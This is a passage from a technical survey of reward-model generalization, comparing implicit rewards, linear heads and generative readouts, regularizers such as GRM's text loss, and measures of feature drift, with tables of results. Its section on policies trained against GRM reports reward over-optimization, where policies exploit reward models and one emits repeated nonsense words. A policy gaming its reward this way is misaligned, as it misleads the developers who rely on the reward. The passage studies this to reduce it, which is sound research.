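Lin and colleagues then changed prompts and responses separately. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same annotators had judged. For new responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had a different language model answer them. The implicit reward did worse than the linear heads in both cases. The comparison was imperfect because the implicit models trained for two epochs at a lower learning rate, while the linear heads trained for one.

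### How one training step changes other rewards

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Noam Razin and colleagues explain the gap by asking how a training step on one pair changes the reward of some other response. They first assume that the backbone is frozen. With a linear head, the change is

Δr(new) = ηg · h_new · (h_A − h_B),

where A is the preferred response in the training pair, B the rejected one, η the learning rate, and g the probability that the model still gave to the wrong ordering. The words of the new response matter only through its hidden state.

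Suppose the preferred response, "yes", has the hidden state (1, 0.2), and the rejected response, "no", has (−1, 0.2). The difference is (2, 0). If "sure" has the hidden state (0.9, 0.3) and "never" has (−0.8, 0.1), the step changes their rewards by 1.8ηg and −1.6ηg. This raises the reward for "sure" relative to "never", even though neither word appeared in training.

With the implicit reward and a frozen backbone, training changes the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. A training step on "yes" and "no" changes only the rows for those two tokens. The probabilities of "sure" and "never" may shift, since probabilities must add up to one, but they shift by the same factor, so the difference between their rewards remains zero. Razin and colleagues prove that when every response is a single token, an implicit reward model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50 percent,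 however long it trains and however good the features are. Under the same conditions, a linear head eventually ranks every pair correctly that the widest-margin separator of the training pairs would, so its accuracy on unseen tokens depends on the quality of the features.

Longer responses can produce worse results than chance. Every token in the new response then interacts with every token in the training pair. For the preferred response, each interaction contributes the inner product of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by

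ρ = 1[same token] − p − q + s.

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The term p is the probability of the new token in the training token's context, q is the probability of the training token in the new token's context, and s is the inner product of the two next-token distributions. If both contexts are alike and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "sure" 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over many tokens, s is about 0.34. If both tokens are "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.34. If the training token is "yes" and the new one is "sure", ρ is −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.34 = −0.46. Rewarding one word can therefore lower the reward of a synonym, because the two are alternatives for the same position in the sentence. The rejected response contributes similar terms with the opposite sign.

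If the backbone is trained too, the formulas gain terms that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. Razin and colleagues therefore studied this case through experiments in which they trained all the weights.

### New wording and new subjects

The simplest experiment used 80 training prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement in one of four fixed wordings, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. The linear head and the implicit reward both learned the original wordings perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the linear head still scored 100 percent, but the implicit reward scored about 2 percent.

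The wordings may account for some of this extreme result. Half of the rejected wordings in training began with "My", and none of the preferred ones did. In the test, every reworded agreement began with "My". An implicit reward model that had learned to lower the probability of "My" at the start of a response would get these pairs wrong. It would still be relying on a superficial token, but this test penalized that reliance unusually directly.

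In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1 either paraphrase the test responses with as little overlap in wording as possible or translate them. When they checked 40 paraphrases by hand, they found one that had changed the meaning. They also tested mathematics and code, which they treat as changes of subject. The table shows average accuracy, including for a generative model that used the probability of "Yes".

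| Test data | Linear head | "Yes" probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.0% |

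The implicit reward was the least accurate on all four versions of UltraFeedback, but it did not lose noticeably more accuracy when the wording changed. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for the linear head and 6.7 for the implicit reward, while translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the linear head and only 3 for the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues argue that even the original test set shifts the wording mildly, since its responses use different words from those in training. This would explain why the implicit reward is already far less accurate on that set.

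Training on mathematics gives clearer evidence, because the readouts did equally well on familiar data and differed only on unfamiliar data. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both readouts scored about 97 percent on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On the mathematics problems in RewardBench, the linear head scored 98.8 percent, the "Yes" probability 91.8 percent and the implicit reward 51.5 percent.

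Neither readout is more robust on every test. The implicit reward did better on code and on one of the mathematics tests, for reasons that have not been established. A linear head trained on chat did no better than chance on RewardBench's mathematics problems, where the implicit reward was right nearly three times out of four.

### Other explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank all correct answers above all incorrect ones by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). This challenges a common explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, which is that the model must raise a correct answer's probability to give it a high reward, and producing a correct answer is often harder than recognizing one. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the factor is at most about 148, so a model that found a correct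 answer once in a billion attempts would still almost never find one. With the same δ and β at 0.01, the value in their experiments, the limit is e^50, which is too large to rule out much in practice.

They therefore also tested the point directly with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. These cycles are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model distinguished real cycles from false ones with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 98.0 percent for the linear head. When asked to produce cycles, the implicit reward model generated no correct ones.

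Two other details of the implicit reward's formula do not appear to explain the gap in generalization, though Razin and colleagues tested both on only one 8-billion-parameter model. The implicit reward uses the hidden states throughout the response, not just the last one, and the earlier ones might be misleading because they reflect only part of the text. But a linear head on the average of all the hidden states generalized much like the standard head. The implicit reward also subtracts the log-probability under the reference model, and removing that term did not close the gap.

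### What the gap means for feature distortion

These results complicate the distortion view because training updated the whole backbone on the same pairs for all three readouts. The linear head and the implicit reward also used the same loss and fitted the training data about equally well. Knowing that the whole backbone was trained is therefore not enough to predict how a reward model will generalize.

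According to the distortion theory, the random head causes the harm, so a readout with pretrained output weights should do better on unfamiliar inputs. The implicit reward's results on code fit this prediction, but its results on paraphrases do not. The "Yes" probability is a better test, since it too keeps the pretrained output weights. After training on chat, it averaged 61.6 percent on mathematics and code, compared with 62.1 for the linear head and 72.0 for the implicit reward. Keeping those weights did not help it there, so the implicit reward's advantage on new subjects must have some other source.

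None of this rules out distortion. Each readout sends a different training signal into the backbone, so the features may have changed by different amounts or in different directions. Razin and colleagues did not measure the features after training. A linear head also relies on the features being good for unfamiliar responses, so any damage to them is more serious. Even if the features are intact, their analysis explains why implicit rewards depend on particular words, but it does not explain why the linear head lost 6.5 points on paraphrases.

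### Generative reward models and the GRAM experiments

As described earlier, training the probability of "Yes" for image rewards preserved more visual understanding than training a new head. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports an advantage for generative reward models in text. Its models read two responses together and name the better one. To score a single response, *GRAM* compares it with a reference response in both orders and averages the model's probabilities of choosing it, which reduces any preference for the first or second position.

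The GRAM paper trains linear heads and generative models on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, with backbones of 8 and 3 billion parameters. It also tries common ways of improving generalization. Its own method, GRAM, adds a preliminary stage in which the model learns to write both responses to each prompt without being told which one people preferred.

| Method | Familiar, 8B | RewardBench, 8B | Familiar, 3B | RewardBench, 3B |
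|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 69.3% | 74.1% | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| Linear head, features frozen | 66.6% | 74.9% | 63.0% | 70.5% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| Generative, embeddings frozen | 65.4% | 82.6% | 63.7% | 76.8% |
| Generative, label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 70.6% | 83.6% |

The plain generative models scored about 6 points higher than the linear heads on RewardBench but 2.5 to 3 points lower on familiar data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generative task is harder because the model must process two responses and an instruction at once, and that this difficulty discourages overfitting.

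However, their comparison changes the input as well as the readout. The linear head scores each response alone, while the generative model is given both and can compare them. The "Yes" model in Razin and colleagues' experiments also scored each response alone, and it had no overall advantage over the linear head on mathematics and code. GRAM's results may therefore depend more on having both responses as input than on keeping the pretrained output weights, although the two experiments also used very different amounts of data.

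Freezing raised the 8B generative model's RewardBench score by 2.6 points but lowered the 3B model's by 2, and it reduced both models' accuracy on familiar data. The 8B model did not improve on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These runs provide little evidence about frozen features, because Wang and colleagues froze only the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into the network's first vectors, and trained the rest of the backbone as usual. For the linear head, they did freeze the backbone's features, which raised the RewardBench score by 0.8 points at 8B and lowered it by 2.3 at 3B.

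Label smoothing treats each preference label as slightly uncertain. If z is the score for the correct verdict minus the score for the wrong one, and ε is the share of belief moved to the wrong verdict, the loss is

−log σ(z) + εz.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second penalizes very large score differences. With ε = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the loss is lowest when σ(z) = 0.9, or z ≈ 2.2. Beyond that point, training no longer pushes the two scores apart. Smoothing therefore removes the unlimited growth that the distortion theory predicts when annotators always agree, but on its own it raised RewardBench scores by less than 1 point.

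The preliminary stage made a much larger difference. In a separate test on summaries, a reward model trained on 5,000 labeled pairs alone reached 56.5 percent accuracy. Adding the preliminary stage raised accuracy to 71.6 percent, or to 67.4 percent when the unlabeled text contained no summaries. This stage trains the whole backbone further before using any preference labels, so GRAM's success is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaving the pretrained features alone is safest.

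GRAM's advantage carried over to reinforcement learning. Policies trained against it won 11.1 percent of comparisons with the benchmark's reference responses, after a correction for length. The win rate was 5.8 percent with the plain generative model, 7.8 with frozen embeddings and 4.1 with a regularized linear head.

### Critics that reason before they score

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares scalar and generative readouts under several degrees of shift. Its models are critics, which some reinforcement learning algorithms use to estimate how likely a partly written solution is to end in a correct answer. A scalar critic replaces the language-model head with a new linear one. The generative critic keeps the original head, writes out its reasoning and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10.

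They trained both kinds on math problems and measured the mean squared error of the estimates on similar problems, then on less familiar ones.

| Shift | Test problems | Error of generative critic | Error of scalar critic | Generative critic's error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DeepScaleR | 0.053 | 0.067 | 20% |
| Mild | MATH500 | 0.080 | 0.131 | 39% |
| Moderate | AIME 2024 | 0.025 | 0.052 | 52% |
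| High | GPQA (science) | 0.030 | 0.058 | 49% |

The generative critic's relative advantage over the scalar critic was larger on all the unfamiliar sets. But the scalar critic's error was lower on AIME and GPQA than on the familiar problems, so these figures do not show its judgment getting steadily worse as problems become less familiar. The error also depends on how hard it is to predict success on each set.

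Shan and colleagues attribute the scalar critic's weakness to limited computation. A scalar critic must produce its estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and results from complexity theory suggest that some value functions require more steps than this allows. A model that writes intermediate reasoning can take as many steps as the problem requires. If this explanation is right, a scalar critic could not estimate those value functions accurately even if its pretrained features were perfectly preserved. Consistent with this, the scalar critics' error hardly changed between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, while the generative critics' error fell as they grew.

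But the generative critic had several other advantages. It was trained first to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then by reinforcement learning on actual outcomes. Its prompt also described the policy's size and average success rate, and removing that description raised its error from 0.051 to 0.058. Before either stage of training, its error was 0.299. After imitating GPT-5, it was 0.137, about twice the scalar critic's error on familiar problems, so the pretrained head and written reasoning were not enough without the reinforcement learning. Training the policy with this critic also took about 2.1 times as much compute per step as with a scalar one.

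### Where scalar heads do better

Scalar heads did best on RMGAP, the benchmark of response styles. One had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97 percent, while the best generative model of similar size that Zhou and Li report scored 66.81 percent. Within the Tulu 3 family, an implicit reward model scored 55.4 percent and a reward model with a linear head scored 62.7 percent. The models were also trained differently, so the readout may not be the only cause of these gaps.

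Zhou and Li's results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct isolate the effect of the readout better, because the model stayed the same while the readout changed. Its accuracy was 66.8 percent when the reward came from the probability of a verdict token, 58.2 percent when the model ranked all the responses in a list, and 43.8 percent when it gave each response a score in words. The last figure is below 50 percent probably because tied scores count as errors. Accuracy therefore varied by 23 points with identical weights and features. Zhou and Li also found that more accurate generative models tended to be more likely to change their ranking when the prompt was paraphrased. Scalar heads balanced accuracy and consistency better.

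A generative model's advantage can also mostly disappear when its verdict is used as a numerical reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, with the same 3-billion-parameter backbone. The generative model was clearly better at ranking pairs on the benchmarks RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but it lost most of this advantage when they used the probability of its verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning. Only the generative model could use the human-written explanations in the data, so even the ranking results do not isolate the effect of the readout.

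A probability measures how sure the model is that a response is better, which may differ from how much better it is. After writing out its reasoning, a model is often almost certain of its verdict. Suppose four responses all beat the reference response, and the model gives each a probability of 0.99. The policy then has nothing to learn from, even if one of the four is far better than the others.

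Wang and colleagues instead had the model compare the policy's responses with one another and rewarded each for the number of comparisons it won. Four clearly ordered responses would receive rewards in the ratio 3:2:1:0. When the verdicts formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, they used an algorithm to search for the ranking that contradicted the fewest votes. Compared with rewards from probabilities, rewards from rankings raised the policy's score from 35.8 to 41.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and from 52.9 to 57.3 percent on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge.

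## Frozen or trained features: what changes with the amount of preference data

Freezing the backbone helped in some of the earlier experiments and hurt in others, and the amount of preference data may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. At each size they compared a frozen backbone, a trained one, and a trained one with an extra loss intended to protect its pretrained features. They call the last design the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). In the main comparison, all the models started from Gemma-2B-it, a Google chat model with about 2 billion parameters.

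### A text loss beside the reward loss

GRM keeps the pretrained language head (the unembedding matrix) beside the new reward head, and both heads read the same hidden states. Training minimizes

L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text, with L_text = −log σ(β log π(y_c | x)).

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, y_c is the preferred response, and π(y_c | x) is the probability the language head assigns to that response. By default, α is 0.01 and β is 0.1. L_text would rise if preference training changed the hidden states so much that the language head could no longer predict ordinary responses.

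The text loss is large enough to matter even at a weight of 0.01. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of about 37 percent, so the response's log-probability is −100. L_text is then about 10 and adds 0.1 to the total, while the reward loss starts near 0.69. For a response this improbable, L_text is almost exactly β times the ordinary language-modeling loss. Yang and colleagues also tried the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.001, which equals α times β, and got similar accuracy. A weight of 0.005 worked less well, giving 72.4 percent on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs, compared with 80.7 percent for 0.001.

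The text loss comes from an argument about adversarial policies. Yang and colleagues start by adding a penalty to the reward loss, equal to the highest value that any policy could reach on

J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting policy. A reward model with a low penalty offers little for a policy to exploit. The policy that maximizes J has a known form,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

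where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. At this maximum, J equals the average of β log Z(x). If the preferred responses have an average reward of zero, this is the same as

−β E[log π*(y_c | x) − log π_ref(y_c | x)].

Lowering the penalty therefore raises the probability that π* gives to preferred responses, as lowering a language-modeling loss does. Rewriting part of the reward loss in the same way gives the DPO loss, a second possible regularizer.

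The last step is much looser. In the derivation, the reward fully determines π*, but computing it would require a sum over every possible response. GRM replaces π* with the language head, which is connected to the reward only through the shared hidden states. The derivation therefore motivates the text loss but doesn't prove that it makes the reward harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler penalty from the same derivation, which has no language head and only raises the rewards of preferred responses. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was almost unchanged, at 70.0 percent compared with 70.3 for ordinary training. Because this penalty leaves out Z(x), the result is not a clean test of the theory, but it suggests that GRM's benefit depends on the text loss.

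### Accuracy at three data sizes

The familiar test uses held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback. The unfamiliar tests are HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, a collection of human judgments comparing six language models' answers to the same questions.

| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
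| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model beat the trained one on HHH-Alignment and matched it on MT-Bench. With 40,000 or more, the frozen model was the worst of the three on every test. The order changed mainly because the trained model improved. Fifty times as much data raised the trained model's accuracy by 6.0 points on familiar pairs, 8.3 on HHH-Alignment and 3.5 on MT-Bench. The frozen model gained less than 2 points on two of the tests and lost 2.4 on HHH-Alignment, so its small head had apparently learned most of what it could from the first 8,000 pairs. Similarly, the small models that Sun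 and colleagues trained on stored hidden states fell behind on helpfulness as the data grew.

More data also meant more training. Yang and colleagues made two passes over each dataset with 16 pairs per update, or about 1,000 updates for the smallest dataset and 50,000 for the largest. The model with 50,000 updates did best on unfamiliar inputs, when it should have done worst if training steadily eroded the features. This is consistent with the distortion theorem, which predicts harm only along directions missing from the training data, because a larger dataset probably leaves fewer directions missing. A larger dataset also makes overfitting less likely, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

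### How much the smallest dataset proves

Yang and colleagues present the result with 8,000 pairs as a demonstration that training distorts pretrained features. The pattern is the right one, since training raised accuracy on familiar pairs by 3.9 points and lowered it on HHH-Alignment by 3.7. But the familiar test has 8,000 pairs and HHH-Alignment only about 220, in four subsets. (The GPT-4 scores that Wang and colleagues report in the GRAM paper fit 56 correct answers out of 58, 54 out of 59 and 50 out of 61 on three of them.)

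A gap of 3.7 points on 220 pairs is about eight pairs. If the frozen and trained models give different verdicts on 20 percent of the pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, so the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. It would pass the usual 95 percent threshold only if the models differed on fewer than about 8 percent of the pairs, which is unlikely when each is wrong about a third of the time. Variation between training runs would add uncertainty. On MT-Bench, which has about 3,300 judgments, the models were 0.1 points apart. The experiment is therefore compatible with either some distortion or none at 8,000 pairs.

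GRM's advantage over ordinary training is more convincing. It appeared at all three sizes, ranging from 6.4 to 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment and from 2.1 to 3.9 points on MT-Bench.

The comparison may also be unfair to frozen features. The head read only the last layer, and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that a probe's depth affects which signals it extracts from frozen features. It is also unclear whether the head was linear, because the GRM paper's main text describes it as nonlinear while the appendix describes all baseline heads as linear. A larger head might not have helped much. *OR Else* (2026) describes a reward model with a frozen, compressed backbone of 1 billion parameters and a nonlinear head of about a million weights. After three passes over 8,000 pairs, it ranked only 60 to 61 percent of those pairs correctly. Overfitting can't explain a low training score,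 so the head must have extracted little of the preference signal from the last layer.

Better regularization of the head may help. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) reports that penalizing the absolute size of the head's weights, which makes the head rely on a small subset of features, raised the test accuracy of a frozen 1-billion-parameter model by at least 3 percent.

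Freezing some parameters may remain useful even with abundant preference data if the model is large enough. In Wang and colleagues' comparison with 400,000 pairs, freezing certain parameters slightly improved the 8-billion-parameter linear-head reward model on unfamiliar tests but made the 3-billion-parameter one worse.

The trained models in the table also used LoRA (rank 32), so they don't show what updating every weight would do. If LoRA limits distortion, full fine-tuning on 8,000 pairs could do more harm than the table suggests.

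### Does the text loss preserve features or teach new ones?

The text loss might help by keeping the hidden states suitable for predicting text, which would fit the distortion view. Or it might teach the model more about the preferred responses, since it trains the model to write them. Yang and colleagues partly separated these explanations by applying the text loss to general pretraining text from websites, scientific papers and books, which contains no information about which responses people chose.

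| Text loss applied to | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.3% | 69.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Preferred responses | 78.7% | 73.0% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Pretraining text | 74.5% | 72.9% | 79.2% | 74.3% |

With 400,000 preference pairs, training GRM to write general text worked as well as training it to write the preferred responses. With 40,000, general text gave nearly all of the gain on MT-Bench but only half of the gain on HHH-Alignment. The 4.2-point difference on HHH-Alignment is only about nine test pairs, so the apparent benefit of the preferred responses could be chance. Most of GRM's advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on learning to write the preferred responses.

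This supports preservation, but not conclusively. Yang and colleagues did not measure how far the hidden states moved. The text loss requires only that the language head can still predict text from these states, so they can move freely in any direction that hardly affects its predictions. Raising the weight on the text loss (α) from the default of 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar data.

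In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method, which penalizes the distance between the trained and pretrained hidden states. Strong models learned preferences from a weaker model's labels, and the penalty raised accuracy in 18 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. The method doesn't train the model to generate text, so preserving features can help even without training on good responses.

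However, methods that don't protect features also produced some of GRM's gains. With 400,000 pairs, an ensemble that averaged the scores of three ordinary reward models reached 76.8 percent on HHH-Alignment and 73.7 percent on MT-Bench. Its improvement was about half of GRM's on the first test and slightly larger than GRM's on the second. Averaging cancels errors that differ between training runs, so part of what GRM corrects may be this variation rather than a consistent distortion.

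### Results on RewardBench

GRM's default reward head has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, while the ordinary reward model has a linear head. The larger head does not explain the gain, because a GRM with a linear head and a smaller α (0.001) did as well or better in most comparisons on RewardBench. The table shows average scores.

| Backbone | Training pairs | Ordinary training | GRM, linear head | GRM, default head |
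|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 40,000 | 64.5% | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| Gemma, 2B | 400,000 | 68.2% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Mistral, 7B | 40,000 | 68.2% | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Mistral, 7B | 400,000 | 76.3% | 79.5% | 77.6% |

The Mistral model trained on 40,000 pairs gained the most, about 10 points. About three fifths of this gain came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 57.9 to 82.5 percent with the linear head. Label smoothing, which has no text loss, reached 79.7 percent there, while a loss with a margin lowered accuracy to 43.6 percent. Scores in that category seem to shift a lot with any change in the loss, so the 10-point average overstates how much the text loss improved overall judgment.

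Yang and colleagues also trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for one pass over a much larger preference dataset. It scored 87.0 percent on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for FsfairX, an existing reward model with the same base model and training data. Most of the improvement was again in reasoning, from 86.4 to 92.3 percent. This result, their only one for full fine-tuning, shows that the text loss can still be useful with abundant data and a larger model, although the two models came from different teams and may have differed in other training details. There was no frozen version for comparison, so we can't tell whether full fine-tuning did better or worse than leaving the features unchanged.

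### Policies trained against GRM

Yang and colleagues also tested for over-optimization. They trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then used them in best-of-n sampling to choose among up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. With the Mistral backbone, GRM raised the average gold score by about 1.5, while the ordinary reward model raised it by about 0.5.

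The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. With the ordinary reward models, the gold score began to fall early in training while the reward model's score kept rising. With GRM, both rose. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, using reward models based on Gemma, GPT-4o preferred the response of the policy trained with GRM in 68 cases and that of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 27. With Mistral, the counts were 73 and 21. Another policy, trained against the lowest score in an ensemble, answered a question about kite flying with a long string of repeated nonsense words.

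These conditions were unusually demanding because Yang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero and nothing else kept the policy near its starting point. However, the prompts came from the same dataset as the reward models' training pairs, so the subjects stayed familiar even as the policy's responses became unfamiliar during training.

When Yang and colleagues reversed 25 percent of the labels, most of the other reward models over-optimized more severely, while GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 without a large decline. The reversal also meant that a quarter of the responses in the text loss were the worse ones. The loss evidently remained useful anyway, which fits the idea that it works mainly by preserving features or limiting overfitting.

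### Later tests of GRM and rival methods

Wang and colleagues retested the text loss on two Llama models with 400,000 preference pairs, and the results differed by model. The loss raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.1 to 77.4 percent on RewardBench and from 76.0 to 79.7 percent on HHH-Alignment. It lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.8 to 71.2 percent on RewardBench and from 76.1 to 72.4 percent on HHH-Alignment. Accuracy on familiar inputs also rose by 3.4 points in the larger model and fell by 2.7 in the smaller. The text loss therefore seems to have made the larger model better overall and the smaller one worse, rather than trading accuracy on familiar inputs for robustness.

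Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, got less favorable results for GRM in reinforcement learning. They used the same gold model, policy and number of training pairs as Yang and colleagues, but in their PPO runs GRM's gold score rose quickly and then declined. In best-of-n sampling with the Gemma backbone, it leveled off. They then made the prompts unfamiliar by training the reward models on a different preference dataset, Skywork. With Gemma, GRM's gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n sampling as the number of responses grew. With Mistral, neither GRM nor the ordinary reward model showed clear over-optimization.

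Zhang and colleagues attribute GRM's problems to a conflict between the reward loss and the text loss, which makes training unstable and sensitive to α. Yang and colleagues' own results with different weights support the claim about sensitivity, and that sensitivity could explain why the 3-billion-parameter Llama model did worse.

Their alternative, SMORM, deliberately changes the features by adding a second linear head that predicts people's ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and training the shared backbone on both tasks. The gold score then rose throughout training, even when only the ordinary reward head guided the policy. With Gemma and 40,000 preference pairs, SMORM scored 71.0 percent on RewardBench, compared with 69.5 percent for the better version of GRM. These results show that training features to represent more qualities can make a reward model more robust.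 They don't show that shaping features is better than preserving them when the data are the same, because SMORM also used extra human ratings.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, changed only the preference loss. Their method subtracts a margin μ from the score difference:

−log σ(r_A − r_B − μ),

where A is the preferred response. The margin is larger when responses have similar hidden states and the model gives them similar rewards. If A leads by 0.8, the ordinary loss is 0.37, but with a margin of 0.5 it is 0.55. The model therefore has to keep working on pairs that are hard to tell apart, and easy pairs contribute less. With Gemma, LoRA and 40,000 pairs, this gave 73.8 percent on Unified-Feedback, 81.3 on HHH-Alignment and 75.2 on MT-Bench, all 2 to 3 points above GRM.

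Li and colleagues took GRM's scores from the original paper instead of retraining it, and the tests differed. They used 1,000 familiar pairs where Yang and colleagues used 8,000, and their HHH-Alignment percentages are consistent with a test of 192 pairs. Their RewardBench comparison also lists a GRM score from the 400,000-pair experiment among the results for 40,000. The lead over GRM is therefore uncertain, but the gain over ordinary training is large, about 5 points on Unified-Feedback, 11 on HHH-Alignment and 6 on MT-Bench. The margin does not limit how far the features can move, so preserving them is not the only way to improve judgment on unfamiliar inputs.

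## Whether drift from the pretrained features causes the failures

Feature distortion explains a reward model's errors on unfamiliar inputs only if reward training moves the features, the movement destroys or hides useful information, and the missing information causes the errors. The first condition is true of almost any reward model whose backbone was trained. The other two are much harder to establish, and a method such as GRM's text loss can raise accuracy without confirming either.

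### Movement without loss

Features can move a long way without changing any reward, for example if they shrink and the head's weights grow to match.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, call this rescaling. They distinguish it from erasure, where the information is gone, and from rerouting, where the information remains but no longer affects the model's decisions. They trained small networks to predict artificial sequences governed by two hidden variables, then trained them further with a reward that depended on only one. In 172 runs, the unrewarded variable's share of the variation in the hidden states fell below a tenth of its original value. In 153 of those, a linear probe could still recover the variable at least 90 percent as well as before. Erasure occurred only after 50,000 steps with heavy weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, and only for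 information that neither the reward nor next-token prediction required.

These networks were policies in artificial worlds, so the proportions may not carry over to reward models. An ordinary reward model also no longer has to predict text, so more of its information can be lost during training.

The same experiments show that a probe can make information seem lost when it has only shrunk. When Li and colleagues shrank some information to 3 percent of its original size, an unpenalized probe still explained 95 percent of its variance, but a probe with a penalty on large weights explained only 14 percent. A new head can also be slow to learn from shrunken information. In one network, the information was still almost fully readable, but its variance had fallen by a factor of 200, and a new head took as long to learn from it as from an untrained network, so the information is effectively lost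 to a developer with a limited training budget.

### What a drift measure detects

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to compare the hidden states of two models. Researchers run the same texts through both models and calculate, within each model, how similar every text's hidden state is to every other's. CKA measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. With the hidden states as the rows of the matrices X and Y, after subtracting the averages, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) gives the linear version as

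CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the hidden states have the same geometry, and lower values mean that they differ more. Rotating all the hidden states or doubling their size leaves CKA at 1.

CKA can't measure how much information a model loses in training, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has two independent features, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. If training erases the smaller one, CKA is still 0.99, because the larger feature dominates the similarities. If training instead makes the larger feature ten times smaller, CKA falls to 0.20, even though no information is lost and a head with a larger weight could undo the change.

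Measurements on language models have the same problem. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), which trained a model on a series of tasks, one version had the lowest CKA on mathematics (0.13), but another version's hidden states had moved farthest, by 97 percent of their original size. That second version also improved most at predicting the mathematics text. The result also depends on the test texts. In *PRISM* (2026), which compares models before and after an extra stage of training, Llama 3.1 changed most on web text, while Granite 3.3 changed most on mathematics problems.

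### Anchoring the hidden states

Le and colleagues ran the most direct test on reward models, in which they limited the drift and measured how accuracy changed. They used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on all three in its category.

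The labels were deliberately imperfect. For each dataset, a small teacher (Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters) learned from half of the training pairs with their correct labels. For each pair in the other half, it then estimated the probability that each response was the better one, and a student with 8 billion parameters learned from those estimates. A second teacher and student came from the Qwen3 series. All models trained for three epochs using rank-16 LoRA and a learning rate of 0.0002, and the results are averages over three runs.

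Anchoring adds a penalty to the student's preference loss. For a response y with T tokens and hidden states of d numbers, the penalty is

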